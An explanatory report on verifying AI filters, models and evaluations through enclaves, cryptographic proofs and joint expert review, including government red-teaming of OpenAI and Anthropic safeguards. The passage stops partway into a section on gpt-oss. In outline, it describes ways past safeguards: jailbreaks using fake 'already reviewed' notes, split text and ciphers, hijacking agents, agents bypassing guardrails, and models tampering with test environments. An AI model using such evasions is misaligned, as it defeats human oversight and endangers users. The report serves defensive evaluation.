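A record of which software ran is only as reliable as whoever produced it. If the operator's own program computes the hash of a filter or a test environment, a dishonest operator can report the hash the other side expects and run something else. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, the processor computes the hash instead. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data private, even from the machine's owner, and can report which code it runs. If the component is closed, though, somebody has to read its code before the hash can show more than that the file hasn't changed.

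### How the hardware vouches for code

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates with which anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Remote attestation then takes five steps:

1. The machine loads the program into the enclave, and the hardware computes its hash. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next one before handing over control, so the hashes cover the whole stack.
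2. The outside party sends a random number that the signed statement must contain. This stops the operator from reusing an old statement.
3. The program receives an input, produces an output and hashes the two together, so that nobody can later attach the statement to a different exchange.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the hash of the input and output.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the program's hash with the expected one, and recomputes the hash of the input and output.

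The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops.

The hash describes the software as it was at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out. If that software can be changed later, the hash is misleading. For example, an administrator could wait for the attestation, log in remotely and edit the code. Enclaves therefore need a stripped-down operating system that accepts no remote logins.

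### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies attestation to the case where a developer might skip the guardrail it advertises. The guardrail runs inside a wrapper program whose code is public. The enclave loads and hashes the wrapper, and the developer then adds its private agent as secret data. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the guardrail checks the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. A user can compile the public code to find the expected hash without learning anything about the agent's instructions.

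The prototype ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. The researchers tested it by altering a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. These trials show that the checks work as designed, but the researchers didn't test an attack on the hardware.

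Guardrail checks and responses took about 25–38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Producing the signed statement added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as the baseline ($0.192 an hour against $0.0104), mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software in memory. The baseline was a very small machine, though, so the ratio would probably be much lower for a developer that already rents large ones.

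The prototype's guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside company's servers, and the wrapper queried it over the internet. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from a named service, but not which weights that service used. The paper leaves it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

An attestation also covers only the response it accompanies, so a user who checks one response out of ten can't be certain about the other nine. In the version built for the messaging service Telegram, the attestation leaves out the user's question, so it doesn't show what the response was answering.

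An agent can be unsafe even if all its attestations are valid. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items, and about 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test wording on a copy until some gets through, then present the harmful response with a genuine proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. The paper's remedy is to let developers add text instructions to the wrapper but no executable code.

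### When the component's code is closed

The supplier of a sealed filter won't publish the code, so the developer can't work out the expected hash for itself. But it could still note the hash of the version it ran its acceptance tests on and refuse to send traffic to any other version, even if the filter runs on the supplier's servers. An unannounced update would change the hash, so the developer would detect it immediately.

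For this to work, the hash has to cover the program, the weights, the threshold and any block lists. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was a rule file, so a hash of the sensor program alone would not have changed.

A hash identifies a component but doesn't show what the component does. It wouldn't show that a filter has a backdoor, for example, and black-box testing can't rule one out. Someone therefore has to confirm that the hash matches code that a person has read.

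A reproducible build makes that connection exact. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets the same file and hash. Trask and colleagues note that a single rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. They have public source code in mind, but a supplier could also show its code to one or two rebuilders under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would then have to trust those rebuilders.

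If the build isn't reproducible, a trusted inspector can read the code, watch the supplier compile it and vouch for the resulting hash, much as accredited laboratories do in other fields. Inspection takes a lot of work. When NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system that runs AI models for phone apps, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it between April and September. The review included source code for one of the system's servers but left out the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath. A developer relying on a review like this should check which parts it covered and which hashes the inspector approved, because every new release has a new hash.

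Suppliers can also publish their own list of approved versions. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure does this for a service that runs language models in a TEE. Its public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the model's standing instructions. Customers can use the policy to detect an unapproved version, but they can't tell from it whether anyone independent looked at the approved ones.

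Trask and colleagues propose another approach for code that nobody outside may read. A secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, and the trade secret lies in how the developer combines them. The enclave can check that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This addresses the risk that the hidden code will copy the other side's data. It wouldn't find a backdoor, because a backdoored classifier can use the same operations as one without a backdoor.

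### When the test and the model are both secret

Enclaves can also protect two parties from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual arrangements for testing a closed model protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. With an enclave, both sides check the attestation before sending in their encrypted secrets, and only the agreed result comes out.

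*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure. A regulator approves the test, the auditor loads it into the enclave, and the developer loads the model. The test runs in a sealed-off part of the enclave and produces a single overall score. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. When a user later talks to the model, a second enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log, so the user knows the developer has not substituted a different model after the test.

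Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The version of Nitro Enclaves they used had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A developer could fairly object that such a score is for a weaker model than the one it sells, though the procedure includes an optional step that proves which full model a compressed one came from.

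The enclave processed 100,000 tokens for $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues summarize the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the run without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs can work inside an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of doing so at less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

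OpenMined, the non-profit behind the software in *Double Blind Evals*, had already tried a GPU enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this deliberately small test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. Each side first saw an invented version of the other's material, so that a researcher could write test code without access to the real material. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

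In 2026 Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, inside an enclave on private questions from two evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used reserve questions from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim.

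The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. Rewriting the model to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was included without being inspected or checked against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the process uses private signing keys, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

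An enclave normally protects a user unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire. The guarantee was considerably weaker here because Google, the cloud provider, also owned the model. The evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google but still had to trust it not to cheat. The arrangement does protect well against accidents, such as questions ending up in a log and later in training data. A repeat on another company's cloud, with an independent party checking the attestation, would be more convincing.

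Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test can run but not how its results compare with those of an ordinary test. NIST plans to run its own evaluations with OpenMined's software and draw on them for voluntary standards.

### Asking questions about private data

An enclave can also protect secret material other than a test. Two parties can place an open model, whose weights both can inspect, inside the enclave and agree on the exact questions it may answer about their private data. Suppose a filter's supplier wants to know how often the filter is wrong on real traffic, but the developer won't share its users' conversations. The model in the enclave could process the conversations and the filter's verdicts, then release only the percentage of verdicts it classifies as wrong.

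*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working research prototype of this general kind, though not for checking filters. In one of its tests, each party asks a model free-text questions about a shared document. A separate model, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, acts as a monitor and rewords text to limit what leaks. The prototype ran on a single GPU with public datasets, and it can't yet identify sensitive information in the inputs on its own.

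The weak point of such a scheme is the model's judgement. The model might misread the conversations, and attestation would confirm only that the agreed model ran, not that its verdict was correct. Because the model's weights are public, either side could also test text on a private copy until it found some that manipulates the verdict, then plant that text in its own data.

Some evaluators want to look inside a model, not just at its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the term "de facto white-box" access for being able to run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, would provide this access through an enclave. A standard interface would give evaluators signals from inside the model but never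 the raw weights, and controls on outgoing data would limit what they could take away. This would help evaluators find abilities that don't show up in the model's answers. The interface still has to be built and tested.

| Project | Model inside the enclave | Secret material | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | None; public stand-ins | Small pilot |
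| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | None; public benchmarks | Prototype |
| Google with AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not given | Real weights and real questions | Pilot |
| *Trusted Model Environment*, 2026 | Language models on one 94 GB GPU | None; public datasets | Prototype |
| ICML proposal, 2026 | None | None | Design |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. If all its weights were in that memory at two bytes each, it has at most about 40 billion parameters. The largest models are much bigger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May 2026 review of the field, judges current enclaves generally unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes, which would fill dozens of such GPUs. The technology is moving toward supporting larger models, since NVIDIA's newer systems also encrypt the links between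 GPUs and include the GPUs in the attestation.

Sources disagree about how mature this technology is. The ICML proposal calls the underlying hardware and software "production-ready", while *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Both can be right, because a chip may work well long before companies learn to manage its keys or connect attestation to their release process. *AI Security Priorities* also reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring enclaves into everyday use.

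### What the parties still have to trust

All of these schemes depend on the chip maker. If its secret keys leak, an attacker can sign false statements that look genuine. The lowest layer of software on the chip is closed, and nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use a special version against one of them. Parties who don't want to rely on a chip maker could use zero-knowledge proofs, which need far more computation.

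Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of particular TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side channels (indirect traces of the computation, such as patterns in encrypted memory), interfere with the enclave from the host machine, or give it false information about where its data is stored. Manufacturers can fix many such faults, and a verifier can then refuse statements from chips with outdated firmware. Physical attacks are harder to deal with. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves usually offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and recommends enclosures that prevent or record tampering. A supplier with valuable test questions should therefore be reluctant to send them to an enclave in the developer's own data centre.

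Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this also makes a leak more likely, because a single broken TEE is enough to expose the model or the questions. The parties have to decide which risk worries them more.

Attestation can't correct a mistake in what the parties agreed to run. If Irregular had run its cyber environments in an enclave with the internet connection open by mistake, the hardware would have signed an accurate hash of the faulty configuration. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its test environment, because the hash would no longer match. This would need software that keeps measuring the environment during the run, since the ordinary hash is taken at launch. One barrier to adoption, according to *AI Security Priorities*, is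 uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the enclave. An evaluator would have to build monitoring and logs into the agreed software from the start.

Finally, the result itself can leak secrets. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it carries about 13 bits. Llama 3.1 in its compressed form holds about 32 billion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in a single score. Full responses can carry far more, and AVERI needed them in the Google pilot because its staff graded the responses themselves. If one side's uninspected code helps produce the output that side receives, the code could hide the other side's secrets in that output.

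Repeated runs are a risk even when each one releases only a score. A developer could remove its model's knowledge of chemistry, run the secret test again and learn from the drop in the score roughly how much of the test concerns chemistry. With enough runs, it could work out which subjects the test covers without seeing a question. The agreement therefore has to specify who receives the result, how detailed it is and how many times the test may run.

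## Can cryptographic proofs replace disclosure?

With cryptographic proofs, the supplier and developer don't have to trust the chip maker. Anyone can check such a proof with ordinary software, and faking one would require solving a mathematical problem that experts consider infeasible. A proof can replace disclosure when the question is whether somebody ran a fixed computation on fixed secret material, but it cannot establish that the material was any good.

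### Commitments

The simplest tool is a commitment. One party publishes a cryptographic hash of a secret file and reveals the file later, either to everyone or only to an arbiter. Whoever receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

Suppose a supplier publishes the hash of a secret 1,000-question benchmark on 1 March. The developer's model does badly on it in April, and the developer suspects that the supplier swapped in harder questions. An arbiter recomputes the hash from the file and compares the file with the log of the test. If both match, the supplier changed nothing after 1 March. But the hash would still match if 100 answer keys had been wrong since 1 March.

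A hash alone does not protect a short secret. A filter's threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so the developer could hash all of them and see which one matches the supplier's hash. The supplier prevents this by adding a long random number to the secret before hashing. The two sides also have to agree on which hash counts, because a supplier could commit to several test sets and later reveal only the one that suits it.

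A supplier can also reveal part of a committed file. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each question, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To prove that a question belongs to the set, the supplier shows the question and about ten hashes from the tree. The developer could therefore pick 60 questions at random for its experts to check while the other 940 stay secret.

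### Proving what a hidden model computed

A commitment to a model's weights doesn't show that the supplier used those weights. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) can show that the committed weights produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights.

The prover first rewrites the model as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Operations that don't fit this form, such as exponentials, become lookup tables. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes tables with 65,536 entries each. The prover then commits to the weights, runs the circuit and proves that all the intermediate values satisfy the circuit's equations.

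The verifier can check the calculation without repeating it. The prover encodes the two sides of an equation as polynomials, and the verifier compares them at a random point. If the sides differ anywhere, so do the polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million (about 2^20) points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws random points from about 2^124 values, so a false equation of that size would pass with a probability of about 2^20/2^124, or 2^−104. Further random numbers can hide what the proof would otherwise reveal about the weights.

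South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to benchmark scores, using a toolkit from a company that employed two of them. The developer runs its secret model on every test item and produces a proof for each, which includes the hash of the weights. It can publish all the proofs so that anyone can compute the score, or it can combine them into a further proof that reveals only the score. A user who doubts which model gave an answer can demand a proof for that answer. If the proof contains the same hash, the answer came from the model that was scored. The developer can send answers immediately and prove them afterwards, so users don't have to wait.

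For a language model with 250,000 parameters (weights), the method took 2,781 seconds per proof and needed a 219 GB key file. Each proof covered one token, so a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken about 32 days on one machine.

### How large a model can be proven?

Proof systems have become much faster since then. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts the overhead of general-purpose systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation, but systems built for language models have far less overhead. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) still cited 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that zkLLM, an older specialized system, took 388 seconds for a run of a model that size.

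The largest measured result comes from FlashProve, which Solberg says Anthropic developed at about the same time as Sable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a different approach that proves only random samples of the computation. In the table, 1 MiB is about 1.05 MB.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
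|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Random samples from one response | 450 s | 8 MiB | Intended, but the security argument is incomplete |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
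| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | The next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

These times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, claims support for an even larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but saying that a system supports a model is a weaker claim than reporting the time for a complete proof.

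Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. Checking took about 10 milliseconds for FlashProve-Next, 2.4 seconds for zkLLM and 19 seconds for Sable.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged the overhead for frontier models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Overhead is still a serious obstacle to proving every response, but the newer results make this judgement look too pessimistic for occasional audits. Sable takes 41–50 times as long to prove a computation as to run it. At that ratio, proving one response in a thousand would add 4–5% to a developer's computing costs.

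Exactness is another obstacle, because AI models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers and the results can vary slightly between machines. Sable instead proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer offered that version to its users, the proof would be about a different model from the one they use. Song's system works with the ordinary model by tolerating rounding errors, but at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check.

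Some methods need less computation but disclose more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes revealing the values along a path through the network. This takes milliseconds, but the proof also contains the weights on that path, so a supplier with secret weights would reveal a few with every check.

### Is a guardrail small enough?

A guardrail is easier to prove than a chatbot because it is usually smaller and returns only a short verdict. Solberg reports that zkGPT, a system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2's smallest version has about 124 million parameters. Image classifiers take even less time to prove. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the proving time for one, VGG-16, fell from 88.3 seconds per image in an early system to 2.2 seconds in a newer one.

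Even 2.2 seconds would exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit. But for small classifiers, it is feasible to prove a random sample of verdicts afterwards. Suppose a supplier runs its filter on its own servers and signs every verdict. At the end of the month, the developer picks 300 verdicts at random and asks for proofs. If all 300 proofs are valid, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the month's verdicts came from other weights. At 30 seconds per proof, one machine could produce them all in two and a half hours.

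Such a proof would replace the version number that a developer otherwise has to take on trust. It wouldn't keep the developer's traffic private, because the supplier has to see a request to run the filter on it. It also wouldn't show an outsider that the developer sent every request to the filter or obeyed the verdicts. An enclave gives parties who trust the chip maker similar evidence about which weights ran, with a small fraction of the computation.

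### Matching two secret lists

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. One classic method works because raising a number to two powers in turn gives the same result in either order. Each side converts its items to numbers, raises them to a secret power and sends them to the other side, which raises them to its own secret power. An item on both lists therefore produces the same final number for each side.

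In a toy version, each party keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose an item has the number 4, the supplier's secret power is 3 and the developer's is 5. The supplier computes 4^3, which leaves 18, and the developer then computes 18^5, which leaves 3. If the developer goes first, 4^5 leaves 12, and the supplier's 12^3 also leaves 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work back to the original item.

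An evaluator could use this method to count how many of its secret questions appear word for word in a developer's training data. It would miss reworded questions. The method keeps both lists private but doesn't check that either party is honest about its list, so the developer could leave out incriminating documents.

### Apple's secret list

In August 2021 Apple published a design for finding known child abuse images among the photos that users upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains how the design built on private set intersection between the list of known images and the user's photos. The design used perceptual hashes, which, unlike cryptographic hashes, are meant to stay the same when somebody resizes or crops a picture.

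The phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list and upload the result with the photo, encrypted so that the phone itself could not read it. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account passed a threshold of matches, initially 30, and then only for the matching photos. According to Apple (2021), a test on 100 million ordinary photos gave three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

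Apple could not check the list itself. It explained that in the United States, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organization that may legally hold such images. Its security review therefore assumed that the list might contain other pictures, through error or because somebody had coerced the organization that made it. The design had several safeguards against this:

- The list would include only hashes that at least two child safety organizations had submitted independently, from countries under different governments.
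- Every phone in the world would get the same encrypted list as part of its operating system. Apple would publish a hash of the list, and users could compare it with the one on their own phone.
- An auditor could confirm that the list with that hash contained only entries common to the organizations' lists. The organizations would vouch for what they had sent Apple without showing the auditor the raw hashes or the images.
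- Apple's staff would look at a low-resolution copy of each matching photo before reporting anyone.

Under this design, a single government could not secretly add a picture to the list. But Apple would also miss any image that only one organization, or only organizations in one country, had listed. The rule wouldn't help if two organizations made the same mistake or two governments worked together, although the staff review might still catch the error.

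Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, judged that Apple's system solved the very hard problem of detecting abuse images while keeping all other photos private. The security experts Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, opposed any scanning on people's own devices, arguing that it creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone and can fail, be evaded and be abused. Better cryptography does not answer this objection. For example, publishing a hash of the list of target images would reveal that the list had changed, but it would not stop a government from demanding the change.

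Apple had postponed the system by early September 2021 and abandoned it by 2023, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, so there is no practical evidence of whether outsiders would have trusted the list. Researchers have continued to work on the technical problem, for example in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023).

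### An audit that looked at the images

NCMEC checked its own hash list more directly, by hiring Concentrix, a content moderation company, to examine every item. Concentrix (2024) reports that nine moderators worked at an NCMEC office from October to December 2023. They reviewed the 538,922 images and videos twice against the legal definition and confirmed 99.99% of them. The 59 exceptions included 50 items that didn't meet the definition and two videos that wouldn't play. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

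The audit provides evidence that Apple's design could not, because people compared each image with the definition. But NCMEC chose the auditor and trained the moderators on its systems, and NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* says the moderators followed its established protocols. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the reported share of time spent reviewing also implies only about four to six seconds per review, although about 60% of the items were videos. That may be enough for obvious cases but seems short for judging whether someone in a video is an adult.

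The published findings also don't cover whether each hash on the list was computed from the image the moderators saw, or which images are missing. NCMEC could address part of this with a commitment, by having the auditor recompute the hashes from the images and publish a hash of the whole list. Companies could then confirm that they had received the audited version. Every later addition would need its own review.

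### Where the specification comes from

A cryptographic proof does not check whether its specification is right. If Epoch AI had committed to its FrontierMath problems and developers had proven every score, all the proofs would have been valid, but Epoch would still have had to correct or remove 42% of the problems. If a filter has a backdoor, a proof will still correctly confirm that the committed weights returned "allow".

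South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For secret benchmarks, they suggest additional proofs about the test set, tied to the same hash. These could show how many questions the set has, or that none of them appears on a public list, because a program can check such facts. Programs cannot yet reliably judge whether a question is fair or an answer key is right, so somebody has to read at least a sample of the questions, and the supplier has to agree on who that will be.

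## Does joint verification by both sides' experts work at AI companies?

Judging whether a test question is fair or a conversation is dangerous often requires knowledge of both the component and the system around it. In joint verification, experts from the supplier and the developer make these judgements together, under agreed limits on what each side sees. AI companies have worked this way several times since 2024, mostly with government bodies. The published cases show that experts working together can find serious faults, some before release, without either side revealing its most sensitive secrets. The cases give outsiders much less reason to trust the results.

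To count as working, joint verification should reveal faults before the component or model goes into use, keep each side's secrets, and let outsiders tell what the experts tested, what they couldn't see, and whether the version they tested is the one in use. Outsiders can judge whether secrets were kept only from how the parties set up the work, because a leak may never be discovered.

In the three best-documented cases, Anthropic built a filter with a US agency, government institutes attacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had made themselves, and outside experts reviewed OpenAI's tests of its own model. None of these cases involves a developer checking a filter it bought. A company that sells filters might refuse a customer the access that these developers gave to governments.

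### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, built their classifier without exchanging classified knowledge or user conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Testing the model there presumably let them use their classified knowledge without sharing it with Anthropic.

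NNSA then shared its list of risk indicators, which it had designed to distinguish possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Both sides could look at every test prompt because the prompts were synthetic.

The reported 94.8% detection rate and lack of false alarms come from a small sample. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts it at more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, Anthropic's percentages imply that about 81 were harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 81 tests is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 3,700 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. It also missed about 11 of the 219 concerning prompts, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

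Even these limits assume that the test prompts were independent, but Anthropic made hundreds of them from NNSA's examples, and many may have been variations on the same few ideas. The two sides also refined the classifier after each round of feedback, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the final figures come from fresh prompts. Anthropic suggested that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 81 prompts are too few to support that. It could have generated 3,000 harmless prompts almost as easily, which would have supported a limit of 0.1%, though someone would have had to check that they were harmless.

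Anthropic alone judged which flags on real traffic were mistaken, such as those prompted by news from the Middle East, so the joint checking seems not to have covered user data. One live test was more informative than the synthetic ones. Anthropic's red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses) sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those prompts the team sent, or estimate what the classifier missed in real conversations.

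The arrangement protected both sides' secrets well because neither had to hand them over. NNSA's feedback improved the filter before launch, but the false alarms about the news appeared only afterwards. Outsiders have only Anthropic's figures to judge how well the filter works.

### Government attacks on the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have had far more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both from September 2025, describe it.

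| Kind of access | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes and several early classifier versions |
| Models with less protection | Versions with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Documents | Safeguard design, and internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, and detailed content rules |
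| Signals from inside the safeguard | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Classifier scores |
| Controls switched off for testing | Selected protections, and the system that bans accounts | Varied with the version tested |

This is grey-box access, since neither company mentions sharing its classifiers' weights. It still gave the testers a large advantage over a real attacker. For example, they saw a score for every attempt, so they could tell whether a small change in wording had brought them closer to getting past the classifiers.

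The UK institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which get around the safeguards on a whole class of forbidden requests. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI found the tests of the complete product especially useful because they revealed ways for harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the filter alone could miss these if the content never reaches the filter.

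At Anthropic, the government testers found they could get content past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and disguised requests with ciphers. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of patching the single fault. An outsider who reported only an error rate probably wouldn't have prompted that change, because the rate wouldn't show why the attack worked.

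Anthropic reports that the testers found faults both before and after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to attackers. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

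Fixes also need to be tested. OpenAI improved its monitors against the universal jailbreaks the UK institute had found and measured them on the same jailbreaks, while the institute kept looking for new ones. By OpenAI's account, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the process, developing a new universal attack set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI has since described regression tests for known jailbreaks in its September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra. Those tests can show that old faults haven't returned, but not whether there are new ones.

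The retest failed for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. The final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from OpenAI's other outside testing campaigns, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it blocked the institute's. A quick compatibility test on delivery might have exposed the fault in time.

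These collaborations clearly find faults, but it is harder to establish how much safer they make the product. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models' safeguards for certain kinds of request. The models were released six months apart. Yet the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The improvement also can't be credited entirely to joint testing, because OpenAI alone ran three other campaigns with more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards.

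Nothing in these accounts suggests that the testers leaked the companies' secrets. The published descriptions of attacks are too general to copy, which protects users but also stops outsiders from checking the fixes. The UK AI Security Institute's own short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details, and refers readers to the companies for other details.

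### Reviewing the method: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so any faults in the testing must be found before release. To learn whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, OpenAI itself trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible.

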